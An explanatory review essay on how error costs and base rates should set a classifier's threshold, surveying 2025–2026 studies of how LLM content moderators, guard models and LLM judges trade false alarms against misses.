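# Do Language Models Reason Correctly About Unequal Error Costs When They Classify?

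## How error costs should set a classifier's threshold

A classifier sorts cases into categories. The simplest kind answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post is harmful or whether a patient has a disease. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of this work. An operator puts the case and a question into the prompt and treats the model's answer as the classification. The operator doesn't have to train a new model for the task and can change the policy by rewording the prompt.

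A yes-or-no classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is a yes when the truth is no, and a false negative, or miss, is a no when the truth is yes. The two seldom do equal harm. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an airport scanner, where a false alarm means a more careful search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can mean a hijacking. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides an exact rule for how much evidence a yes should require, given the harm each error does. Whether language models follow that rule when a prompt states the costs is an empirical question.

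### Two ways to get a probability from a model

The rule takes a probability as its input. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the tokens used as labels. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of patients and had them answer HIGH or LOW for the risk of diabetes. They added up the probabilities of the single-token spellings of HIGH, did the same for LOW, and divided the HIGH total by the sum of the two. If the HIGH spellings get 0.3, the LOW spellings 0.6 and unrelated tokens the rest, the result is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

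The other way is to ask the model for a probability. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, showed a model the evidence with no mention of actions or payoffs, asked for the probability five times, and averaged the replies. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but the elicited probability is generated text and might have little to do with whatever produces the model's decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a test for this problem, which checks whether knowing the model's action helps predict the truth when the elicited probability is already known. If it does, the elicited probability leaves out something the model extracted from the evidence.

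The evidence on which reading is better is mixed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three domains and fitted a single hidden "degree of belief" to them. Stated probabilities measured this belief fairly well, especially in the most capable models. But Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, cites earlier work in which token probabilities separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did.

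Once the prompt mentions costs, the probabilities of the label tokens no longer cleanly measure the model's belief. Under a heavy penalty for misses, HIGH may be the correct answer for a patient with a 15% chance of diabetes, so a model that reasons well should put more probability on HIGH even if its estimate of the patient's risk stays the same. This is a good reason to elicit the probability of diabetes in a separate query that leaves out the costs.

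### The threshold

Write p for the probability that the truth is yes, given the evidence, cFP for the cost of a false positive and cFN for the cost of a false negative. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. A yes goes wrong with probability 1 − p, and a no goes wrong with probability p, so:

Expected cost of yes = (1 − p) × cFP

Expected cost of no = p × cFN

Yes is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × cFP ≤ p × cFN. Collecting the terms in p gives cFP ≤ p × (cFP + cFN), and dividing gives the decision threshold, the probability at which the answer should switch to yes:

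p∗ = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Suppose a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. The threshold p∗ is then 1/11, or about 0.091. If a post has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, flagging it costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and letting it pass costs 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. The classifier should flag the post, even though it is four times as likely to be harmless as harmful. It can therefore be optimal to act as if one class is true when another is more probable. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats this as the essence of the subject.

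The threshold depends only on the ratio of cFN to cFP. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, a ratio of 5:1 gives 0.167, and a ratio of 1:10, where a false alarm is the worse error, gives 0.909. The threshold falls more slowly as the ratio rises. Going from 1:1 to 10:1 lowers it by 41 percentage points, to 0.091, but going on to 20:1 lowers it by only four more, to 0.048. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model distinguishes 10:1 from 20:1 therefore needs cases with probabilities between 0.048 and 0.091. The post at 0.2 can't show the difference because it should be flagged under both ratios.

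Medicine has the same formula in different notation. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write out the classic answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease and H is what it costs a patient who doesn't. B is the cost of a miss and H the cost of a false alarm, so this is p∗ again. (Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for ordering a test first, which gives two thresholds with testing in between, much like the rules for abstaining.)

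Correct decisions often cost something too, since a rightly treated patient still bears the side effects. In that case each error's cost should be the *extra* cost over the correct decision in the same situation:

p∗ = (cFP − cTN) / ((cFP − cTN) + (cFN − cTP))

Here cTN and cTP are the costs of a correct no and a correct yes. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies this version to atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder that can lead to stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218.

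Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank that approves a purchase loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars. With these values, the bank should refuse a 100-dollar purchase when the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a 1,000-dollar purchase when it reaches just under 4%.

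### Base rates

The p in the formula has to be the probability in the population where the classifier is used. Test sets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, unlike almost all real streams of posts.

Suppose half the posts in a test are harmful, and the evidence in one post makes it 50% likely to be harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often such evidence appears in harmful posts as in harmless ones. Here the odds are 1:1 both before and after, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The evidence is uninformative, and the 50% comes entirely from the share of harmful posts in the test. Where one post in a hundred is harmful, the odds start at 1:99 and stay there, so a post with the same evidence is 1% likely to be harmful.

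If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, flagging a post that has a 50% chance of being one that should be flagged has an expected cost of 0.5, compared with 5.0 for passing it. At a 1% chance, passing is the better choice, with an expected cost of 0.10 compared with 0.99 for flagging. Elkan proves the general formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that the mix of classes changes but the posts within each class look the same as before.

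To justify flagging a post in the 1% stream, the evidence must raise the odds from 1:99 to 1:10, which needs a likelihood ratio of 9.9. A post with that much evidence against it would score 0.908 on the balanced test. An operator who uses balanced-test scores in the stream without adjusting them should therefore flag at 0.908, not 0.091, even though misses are ten times as bad as false alarms. Landy notes that baggage screeners and radiologists are in this position, with costs that favour a lenient standard and base rates that favour a strict one, and that people set their standard poorly when base rates are far from even.

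The problem is a little worse for a language model because prompts often omit the base rate, so the model's probability depends on an implicit one. If the model lets a suspicious post through, an observer who sees only the decision can't tell whether it misapplied the costs or assumed that harmful posts are rare.

### The ROC curve and the best operating point

Each threshold gives a classifier a true-positive rate, which is the share of real positives it catches, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of real negatives it wrongly flags. This pair of rates is the classifier's operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

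*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example from mammography. With a threshold of 0.05 for the probability of cancer, the true-positive rate might be 0.80 and the false-positive rate 0.20. With a threshold of 0.02, they might be 0.95 and 0.50. The lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 30 more of every 100 healthy women. Whether that is worth it depends on the base rate as well as the costs. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, there are 99 healthy women for each sick one, and each additional cancer found comes with 198 additional false alarms. The lower threshold is then better only if a miss is more than 198 times as bad as a false alarm.

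The same reasoning locates the best point on the whole curve. Lower the threshold by a hair, so that the true-positive rate rises by a small amount *a* and the false-positive rate by a small amount *b*. With a base rate of π, this saves π × cFN × *a* and costs (1 − π) × cFP × *b*. The move pays for as long as *a*/*b*, the slope of the curve, is above

(1 − π)/π × cFP/cFN

and the best operating point is where the slope equals this number. (The National Academies' *Appendix D* gets there with calculus.) For a 10:1 cost ratio on a balanced test the best slope is 0.1, far up the flat right-hand end of the curve, where the classifier flags nearly everything. With one harmful post in a hundred it is 9.9, near the steep left-hand end. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a borderline case there, which is why 9.9 turns up again. For comparison, Swets and colleagues put the thresholds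 that people use in practice between slopes of about 5 and 1/5.

### Discrimination, calibration and the criterion

A classifier's error costs depend on three easily confused properties. Discrimination is how well its scores separate positives from negatives, regardless of the threshold. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five posts given a 0.2 probability of being harmful should be harmful. The threshold is the lowest score at which the classifier answers yes.

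The better a classifier discriminates between positives and negatives, the higher its ROC curve lies. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under this curve, which equals the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

Signal detection theory, whose classic text is a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets, offers a second measure. It assumes that each case yields an amount of evidence on a single scale, with two bell curves of equal width, one for negatives and one for positives further up. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence that the observer requires before saying yes. Landy measures it from the centre of the negatives' curve. Both follow from the two observed rates, with z standing for the conversion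 of a proportion into standard deviations:

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −z(false-positive rate)

In Landy's worked example, an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35, so d′ is 1.169 and the criterion c is 0.385. The best criterion is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β is the best slope from the previous section. Costs and base rates enter this formula only through β, so they should change the criterion but not d′.

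This example also shows why accuracy, the share of correct answers, can't reveal a misplaced threshold. If the 120 trials are posts, half of them harmful, and a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1, the observer is right 72% of the time at an average cost of 1.26 per post. With β at 0.1, the best criterion is −1.39. At that criterion, the true-positive rate is 0.995 and the false-positive rate is 0.917, so accuracy drops to 54%, barely above chance, while the average cost drops to 0.49. Choosing between the two thresholds by accuracy would therefore select the one with more than twice the average cost.

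Accuracy misleads even more when positives are rare. If one post in a hundred is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) used the limitations of accuracy to argue for ROC curves. Swets and colleagues extend this criticism to half a dozen other indices that various fields treat as measures of accuracy, even though they change with the threshold.

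A classifier can discriminate perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving all of a classifier's probabilities doesn't change the order of the cases, so the ROC curve stays the same. But a post whose true probability is 0.16 would then get 0.08, which is below the 0.091 threshold. A classifier that gives every post the base rate of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two posts apart. Recalibration or an adjusted threshold can correct for poor calibration, but poor discrimination requires a better model or better evidence.

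Cacioli tried to show this separation in language models by testing how well the probability of a model's answer to a trivia question distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had lower calibration error than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral scored higher on a relative of d′ that allows for bell curves of unequal width (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concludes that Mistral needs a different criterion more than it needs more capability. Mistral's lead looks fragile, because Llama has the larger area under the ROC curve (0.773 against 0.713) and Mistral's 1.97 falls to between 1.45 and 1.59 when Cacioli groups the scores differently. The general point doesn't depend on that lead, since calibration error doesn't measure discrimination.

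### Capping one error rate instead

Minimising expected cost requires someone to decide, for example, how many wrongly removed posts are as bad as one missed threat, and often nobody wants to. The main alternative, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed for hypothesis testing in the 1930s, caps one error rate and then minimises the other. Swets and colleagues describe the version that maximises the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They say it is useful when someone can state that a rate of, for example, 0.10 is acceptable and anything greater is intolerable.

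A cap on the false alarm rate suits cases where a law or contract sets the limit, or where the people affected can't agree on a common scale for the two harms. It also helps when the base rate is unknown or drifts, because neither error rate depends on it. Where the costs can be estimated even roughly, minimising expected cost is better, because a cap gives no weight to false alarms below the limit and rules out any above it, however many misses allowing one more would prevent.

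Capping the false-positive rate still implies a cost ratio, and whoever chose the cap may not agree with it. If Landy's observer has a cap of 0.10, the criterion moves to 1.28, the true-positive rate falls to about 0.46, and the slope of the curve at that point is about 2.3. On a balanced set, that is the best operating point for someone who thinks a miss is less than half as bad as a false alarm. Where one post in a hundred is harmful, it is the best point for someone who thinks a miss is 44 times as bad as a false alarm.

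When a prompt caps the false-positive rate at 10%, a model that sees one post at a time can't work out from its probability alone whether flagging that post respects the cap, because the rate depends on decisions over many cases. A cost ratio sets a threshold for each case. That threshold and the model's probability determine the right answer, so the model's decision can be checked.

### What correct reasoning requires

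If a model gets such a case wrong, the final answer doesn't reveal which step failed, so it helps to test the steps separately.

The probability should stay put when only the stakes change. Making a miss more expensive provides no evidence that the post is harmful. Yamin and colleagues check this by eliciting the probability without costs, then having the model state it again alongside its decision, and measuring the gap. Because sampled answers vary anyway, they compare the gap with what random variation alone would produce. (One could object that in real life the stakes are sometimes informative: an operator who warns that misses are catastrophic may well be the one with the dangerous cases. In an experiment that attaches every cost ratio to the same cases, that excuse is weak.)

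The decision should then follow from the probability. One of Yamin and colleagues' cases is a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine first-year courses. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. These costs imply a threshold of 0.091, which the prompt doesn't state, so the model has to derive it or act as if it had. A model that estimates the chance of dropping out at 0.2 and withholds support has made an error given its own estimate, whether or not that estimate was good. This tests only whether the model's decisions are coherent with its probabilities, so a model could pass with badly calibrated probabilities and still incur large costs.

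The threshold also has to move in the right direction and by the right amount. Liu and colleagues check the direction with what they call a mirror test, in which a higher penalty for misses should push answers towards HIGH and a higher penalty for false alarms should push them towards LOW. A model that merely reacts to a big number in the prompt would move the same way both times. A threshold can also move in the right direction but not far enough. If a 10:1 ratio lowers a model's threshold from 0.5 to only 0.3, the post at 0.2 still gets through, at an expected cost of 2.0 instead of 0.8. People typically make this kind of error too. In the experiments that Landy reviews, observers shift their criterion the correct way when payoffs or base rates become unequal, but they stop short of the theory's optimum.

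Finally, equivalent wordings should give the same decision. Smolin and Wilder word one problem as an instruction to act above a probability of 33%, as a statement that misses count twice as much as false alarms, and as a bet at 2:1 odds. All three set the same threshold for anyone minimising expected cost. Yamin and colleagues use eight wordings, including an insurance purchase, a trade and a bare ratio of losses, and Liu and colleagues paraphrase a single sentence about costs in three ways. If a model classifies the same patient differently when told "a missed diagnosis is ten-fold more serious" than when told "a missed diagnosis costs ten times as much", the wording is affecting its threshold.

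## Which errors LLM moderators make, and whether a stricter policy changes them

In content moderation, a false alarm silences a user or wastes a reviewer's time, and a miss leaves a threat or abuse online. Most tests of LLM moderators don't specify the costs of these errors and only compare the model's verdicts with human labels. They can still show which error a model makes more often when nobody has told it which is worse. Some also change the policy in the prompt to see whether the verdicts change with it.

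### Opposite error profiles

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) turned seven public safety datasets into one task, deciding whether to flag an item. The items include harmless requests that sound dangerous (XSTest), prompts that try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving (WildGuard), statements about social groups (ToxiGen) and descriptions of moral and immoral acts (Ethics). The other three datasets, BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxiChat, contain prompts and conversations with a range of harms. Hu took about 200 items from each dataset, roughly half of them harmful. The instruction stated no error costs and asked each model to answer (A) to flag or (B) not to flag, with a confidence from 1 to 10.

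Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama flagged a ToxiGen item in which someone says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing, while OLMo passed one that would bar disabled children from public schools. Both models are weak, with accuracies of 54% and 68%, but accuracy alone doesn't show that they err in opposite directions. Two OpenAI models that Hu ran for reference, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, were right about 85% of the time and had higher miss rates (25% and 19%) than false-alarm rates (6% and 10%).

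At least some of the apparent leniency or caution in these small models is a tendency to pick one answer position, so these profiles are not reliable evidence that Llama is a cautious moderator and OLMo a permissive one. Hu also swapped the letters so that (B) meant flag, which did not change the costs of the errors. On the Ethics items, OLMo had missed 80% of the immoral acts and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. It seems to have favoured (B) whatever (B) meant. Gemma-2-9B changed in the opposite direction, as if it favoured (A). The swap reversed the direction of the errors in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset that Hu tried, and rewording the instruction reversed it in one.

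### Which moderator costs least

Hu compares moderators with a formula for the expected cost per item, measured in false alarms:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the base rate of harmful content, λ is the cost ratio, and FA and Miss are the model's two error rates. With 5% of content harmful, OLMo and Gemma (which wrongly flags 27.2% of benign items and misses 7.5% of harmful ones) compare as follows:

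OLMo: 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × λ × 0.541 = 0.0931 + 0.0271λ

Gemma: 0.95 × 0.272 + 0.05 × λ × 0.075 = 0.2584 + 0.0038λ

OLMo and Gemma do equally well when a miss is about 7.1 times as bad as a false alarm (λ ≈ 7.1). OLMo is better below that ratio and Gemma above it. The break-even ratio depends heavily on how much of the content is harmful. On a balanced set it is 0.37, so Gemma is better even if false alarms are twice as bad as misses. When 1% of content is harmful, it is 37.

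The table extends the calculation to two more models and to a moderator that never flags anything. Costs are per 100 items at a 5% base rate.

| Moderator | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost at 1:1 | 5:1 | 10:1 | 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 26.2 | 27.7 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
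| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.097 | 0.194 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 28.6 |

Hu recommends OLMo when harmful content is rare, but gpt-5.4-mini makes fewer errors of both kinds, so its error cost is lower at every cost ratio. At a 5% base rate, OLMo beats Qwen2.5-32B only for cost ratios below about 3.7, and flagging nothing beats OLMo for ratios below about 4.1. Both limits scale with the base rate in the same way, so whenever OLMo beats Qwen2.5-32B, flagging nothing is better still.

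### Confidence scores and dedicated guards

The formula takes each model's error rates as fixed. An operator who can read the model's probabilities could instead move its threshold, if those probabilities are reasonably accurate. Hu found all six general-purpose open models overconfident. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy (expected calibration error) ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama. OLMo's error was 0.127, almost as low as Qwen's, but it had the highest miss rate.

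Temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibrated probabilities, divides the log-odds of flagging by one number per model, fitted on items with known labels. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts, because dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move a probability across 0.5, though it can change verdicts at any other threshold.

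Hu also measured models' confidence in two ways, from the probabilities of their label tokens and by asking them for a 1–10 rating. The ratings were better calibrated for all six models, but the label probabilities were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. That ranking matters when humans review the least confident verdicts. Handing the least confident half to humans lowered Gemma's error rate on the rest from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's only from 32% to 25%.

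Hu also ran four dedicated guards, which are models fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. All four had false-alarm rates below the general-purpose average of 33%, though Llama raises that average considerably. Their miss rates varied more. WildGuard missed 11% of harmful items and Aegis 17%, though the training data for each overlaps with one of the datasets. Llama Guard 3 missed 35% and ShieldGemma 50%.

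ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are probably items outside that policy. The general-purpose models have a similar problem on the Ethics items, where the label marks an act as immoral but the instruction is about unsafe content. A high miss rate can therefore come from a high threshold for flagging or from a narrower definition of harm than the one the labels reflect.

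### Newer models, a cap and real posts

Hu's open models are small and mostly date from 2024. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 open models with a cap on false alarms, using the lowest threshold for each model that flagged at most 5% of safe items. At its default threshold, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 score of 88.5% on user requests. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the true-positive rate.) Under the cap, it caught only 46.6% of the harmful requests.

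The problem is that a reasoning model works through the case in text before its verdict, which usually leaves the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1. Mistaken flags can get nearly the same scores as correct ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the mistaken flags also removes many of the correct ones. The classifier that Ovalle and colleagues trained to output graded scores had almost the same F1, 88.8%, and caught 78.6% under the cap. They also built the benchmark, so the classifier's lead may be smaller on other benchmarks. An operator who wants to apply a cost ratio by moving the threshold would have the same problem with DeepSeek's scores.

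Tests on real posts come closer to the conditions an operator faces. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% harmful. Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the harmful posts with a precision of 0.55, and GPT-5.6 caught 58% with a precision of 0.31. Per 1,000 posts, that is about 9 misses and 15 false alarms for Gemini, and 11 misses and 35 false alarms for GPT-5.6. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms but missed about 24 of the 27 harmful posts. Gemini's errors therefore do less total harm than those of Bluesky's system if a miss is worse than a false alarm, and GPT-5.6's do if a miss is more than about 2.8 times as bad. Both thresholds are rough because the sample contained so few harmful posts.

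Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of Bluesky's policy the prompt contained. Models flagged the most content when given only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, and far more than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules on each category's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. An instruction can therefore change a moderator's operating point substantially without mentioning costs. Fine-tuning for safety may make models harder to adjust this way. A Llama guard model had an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and a gap remained even with the full policy.

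### A stricter definition is different from a higher cost

Operators can ask for stricter moderation in two ways. They can broaden the definition of harm, for example by adding mild insults to the list of violations, or they can keep the definition and say that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Either instruction should lead the model to flag more posts, but the additional posts should differ.

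Suppose one post is plainly a mild insult and another has a 20% chance of being a serious threat. Under the new definition, the insult becomes a violation, and the model should be nearly certain of it. The possible threat stays at 20%, below a threshold of 0.5. Under the cost instruction, the threshold falls to 0.091, so the model should flag the possible threat but still pass the insult, which remains permitted. The new definition changes the correct labels, and therefore the probability that a post violates the policy, while the cost instruction changes only the threshold. A model could therefore follow definitions perfectly without being able to reason about costs.

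### Strict, moderate and loose enforcement

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests different definitions of unsafe content, although it describes them as levels of strictness. Its benchmark, FlexBench, has 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses. Human annotators corrected a language model's initial labels and placed each item in one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Strict enforcement treats everything above benign as unsafe. Moderate enforcement permits benign and low items, and loose enforcement also permits moderate ones.

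Most guard models give a fixed verdict of safe or unsafe, so Ding and colleagues read the probability of "unsafe" from the label tokens and used held-out items to choose separate thresholds for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. Qwen3Guard's F1 on user prompts still fell from 83.0 under strict enforcement to 75.2 under moderate and 67.1 under loose, and WildGuard's fell from 78.8 to 59.2. Ding and colleagues conclude that such moderators are brittle when the definition of unsafe shifts.

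Some of this decline occurs because F1 tends to fall when a smaller share of items is unsafe. Half of the items are benign and each other tier makes up an eighth, so the unsafe share drops from 50% under strict enforcement to 25% under loose. A moderator with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in every regime would score 84 under strict enforcement and 76 under loose, which is half of Qwen3Guard's decline without any loss of skill. The threshold tuning also failed in some cases. On responses under moderate enforcement, WildGuard's tuned score is 54.55, the same as if it had flagged everything, while its original verdicts score 77.54.

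Closed models such as GPT-5 received a written instruction for each regime instead of a tuned threshold, so their results are more relevant to the question of reasoning. GPT-5's F1 on user prompts was 71.0 under strict enforcement, 77.6 under moderate and 71.3 under loose. But in the paper's appendix, the strict and moderate instructions for user prompts are identical, as are the moderate and loose instructions for responses. If Ding and colleagues used the instructions as printed, GPT-5's gain of nearly seven points from strict to moderate came from a change in which labels counted as correct, since its instruction stayed the same.

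Their own moderator, FlexGuard, gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and an adjustable threshold sets how strict the moderation is. To train it, they had a stronger language model score items against a written rubric. They then rescaled each score to 0–40 if the item's original label was safe and to 40–100 if it was unsafe, so a raw score of 70 became 28 for a safe item and 82 for an unsafe one. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right category of harm and for scoring close to the target, with a larger reward the closer it got.

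The operator can use the rubric's thresholds (20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose) or pick the thresholds that maximise F1 on a small labelled sample. With the second method, FlexGuard scored 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 on user prompts under the strict, moderate and loose regimes. A version trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3 across the regimes, compared with 81.8 for the full method, so most of the benefit came from learning degrees of severity.

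However, FlexGuard's score measures how bad an item is, while the threshold formula needs the probability that the item is a violation. A score of 20 doesn't mean a 20% chance of harm, so an operator with a 10:1 cost ratio can't set the threshold to 9.1. The operator would have to use labelled data to find the threshold with the lowest total error cost, and the model would play no part in weighing the errors.

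### Applying the criterion in the prompt

When the definition of unsafe content changes, a moderator that follows instructions should change its answer on exactly the items whose correct label changes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this with three definitions. Under the appearance criterion, a text is unsafe if offensive or otherwise sensitive language is severe, repeated or dominant. Under the intention criterion, the author must express or encourage harmful behaviour. Under the demonstration criterion, the text must itself contain practical guidance for causing harm. A question about how to kill someone and get away with it is unsafe under the intention criterion but not under the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions.

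Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B on four moderation datasets, asking about one criterion per query. The datasets had no labels for the separate criteria, so GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, such as the author's support for the act and the presence of step-by-step methods, and fixed formulas turned the ratings into labels. On 200 texts, the majority verdict of five human annotators matched these labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

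The most informative measure is how often a model gets both answers right on texts that two criteria label differently. The table shows the results for intention and demonstration.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | Toxic-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

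The Toxic-Chat scores are worse than guessing, which would get both answers right 25% of the time. A model that ignored the criterion and gave the same answer to both queries would score zero. Llama, for example, called the murder question unsafe both times. GPT-5.2 did much better on pairs that included the appearance criterion, getting 41% to 86% of them right. Label errors must lower all these scores somewhat, especially for intention, on which pairs of human annotators agreed only 71% of the time, but they can hardly explain a score as low as 6%.

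Other work on changing definitions supports the same conclusion. *GMP* (2026) reports that more than 20 models had trouble following rules in the prompt that contradicted their trained judgements. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes the problem in guards to a shortcut learned in training, where they match surface features of the content to a fixed label. Its remedy is to train guards on the same content under different policies, recomputing the label for each policy.

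*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests moderation systems before and after a revision to a real policy. It uses 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform RedNotes, classified into four levels of risk. New exemption rules changed the correct label of 20% of the posts. A model that had only the policy in its prompt correctly identified an average of 50% of the posts at each risk level before the revision and 46% after it. A fine-tuned model fell from 77% to 66%. A system that looks up similar past cases, whose labels the operator can edit, went from 84% to 83%. Lu and colleagues designed that system, and its advantage comes from taking the policy out of the model.

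### Moderation with stated costs

None of these tests includes a cost instruction, and there seem to be no published moderation tests that put a numerical cost ratio in the prompt. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of a human review at 0.4 to 0.9 times that of a wrong verdict, but it uses this ratio outside the model, in a rule that decides when to call a human. It also assigns the same cost to misses and false alarms.

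The closest match comes from code review, where a model decides whether to accept a proposed change. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compares the probabilities that four LLM reviewers gave when the prompt set a cost of 10 with those they gave when the costs were equal. When the same threshold was applied to both sets for decisions at cost 10, the probabilities from the cost-10 prompt led to larger losses for all four reviewers. The losses would have been the same if stating the cost had not changed the probabilities, so the instruction seems to have wrongly altered the reviewers' estimates. The equal-cost probabilities weren't much use either. With them, one reviewer accepted nothing, for a loss of 1.00, and the other three accepted about 2% of the changes and lost slightly more.

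### Why error rates don't reveal a cost ratio

Even a large labelled benchmark can't show how a moderator weighs its errors, because different beliefs about how common harmful posts are, combined with different views of how bad each error is, can lead to the same error rates. For example, the signal-detection formulas give OLMo a d′ of about 1.2 and an ROC slope of about 2.3 at its operating point, though these estimates are rough because Hu's rates are averages over seven datasets. That operating point is best for someone who is judging balanced items and thinks a false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a miss. It is also best for someone who expects 5% of posts to be harmful and thinks a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Hu's data fit both descriptions equally well, and the letter swap suggests that neither is right.

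Llama's high flag rate is also a misleading measure of how heavily it weights misses. It flags 85% of benign content, but on balanced items its operating point is optimal when a miss is only about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Its d′ is about 0.4, so it can barely tell harmful items from benign ones. With evidence this weak, a classifier should flag nearly everything as soon as misses are slightly worse than false alarms.

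An operator choosing between fixed moderators needs only the base rate, the cost ratio and each moderator's error rates, which a labelled benchmark provides. Testing whether a model reasons about costs requires an experiment that elicits the model's probability for each item and then changes only the costs in the prompt.

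## Error rates of LLM judges and document screeners

Developers also use language models to grade the work of other models. An LLM judge reads an answer, sometimes along with a reference solution, and decides whether to accept it. A wrong acceptance lets a bad answer through, and a wrong rejection throws out a good one. (Some studies treat "accept" as the yes and others "reject", so "false positive" can mean either error.)

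Wrongly rejecting a claim and wrongly accepting one rarely have equally serious consequences. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) considers a judge that checks claims against source documents. A wrong rejection means the system has to retry, escalate or hedge, while a wrong acceptance gives users a fabrication marked as verified.

### Lenient and strict judges

Many LLM judges accept too many invalid items. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. About 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid items and rejected 25%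 of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

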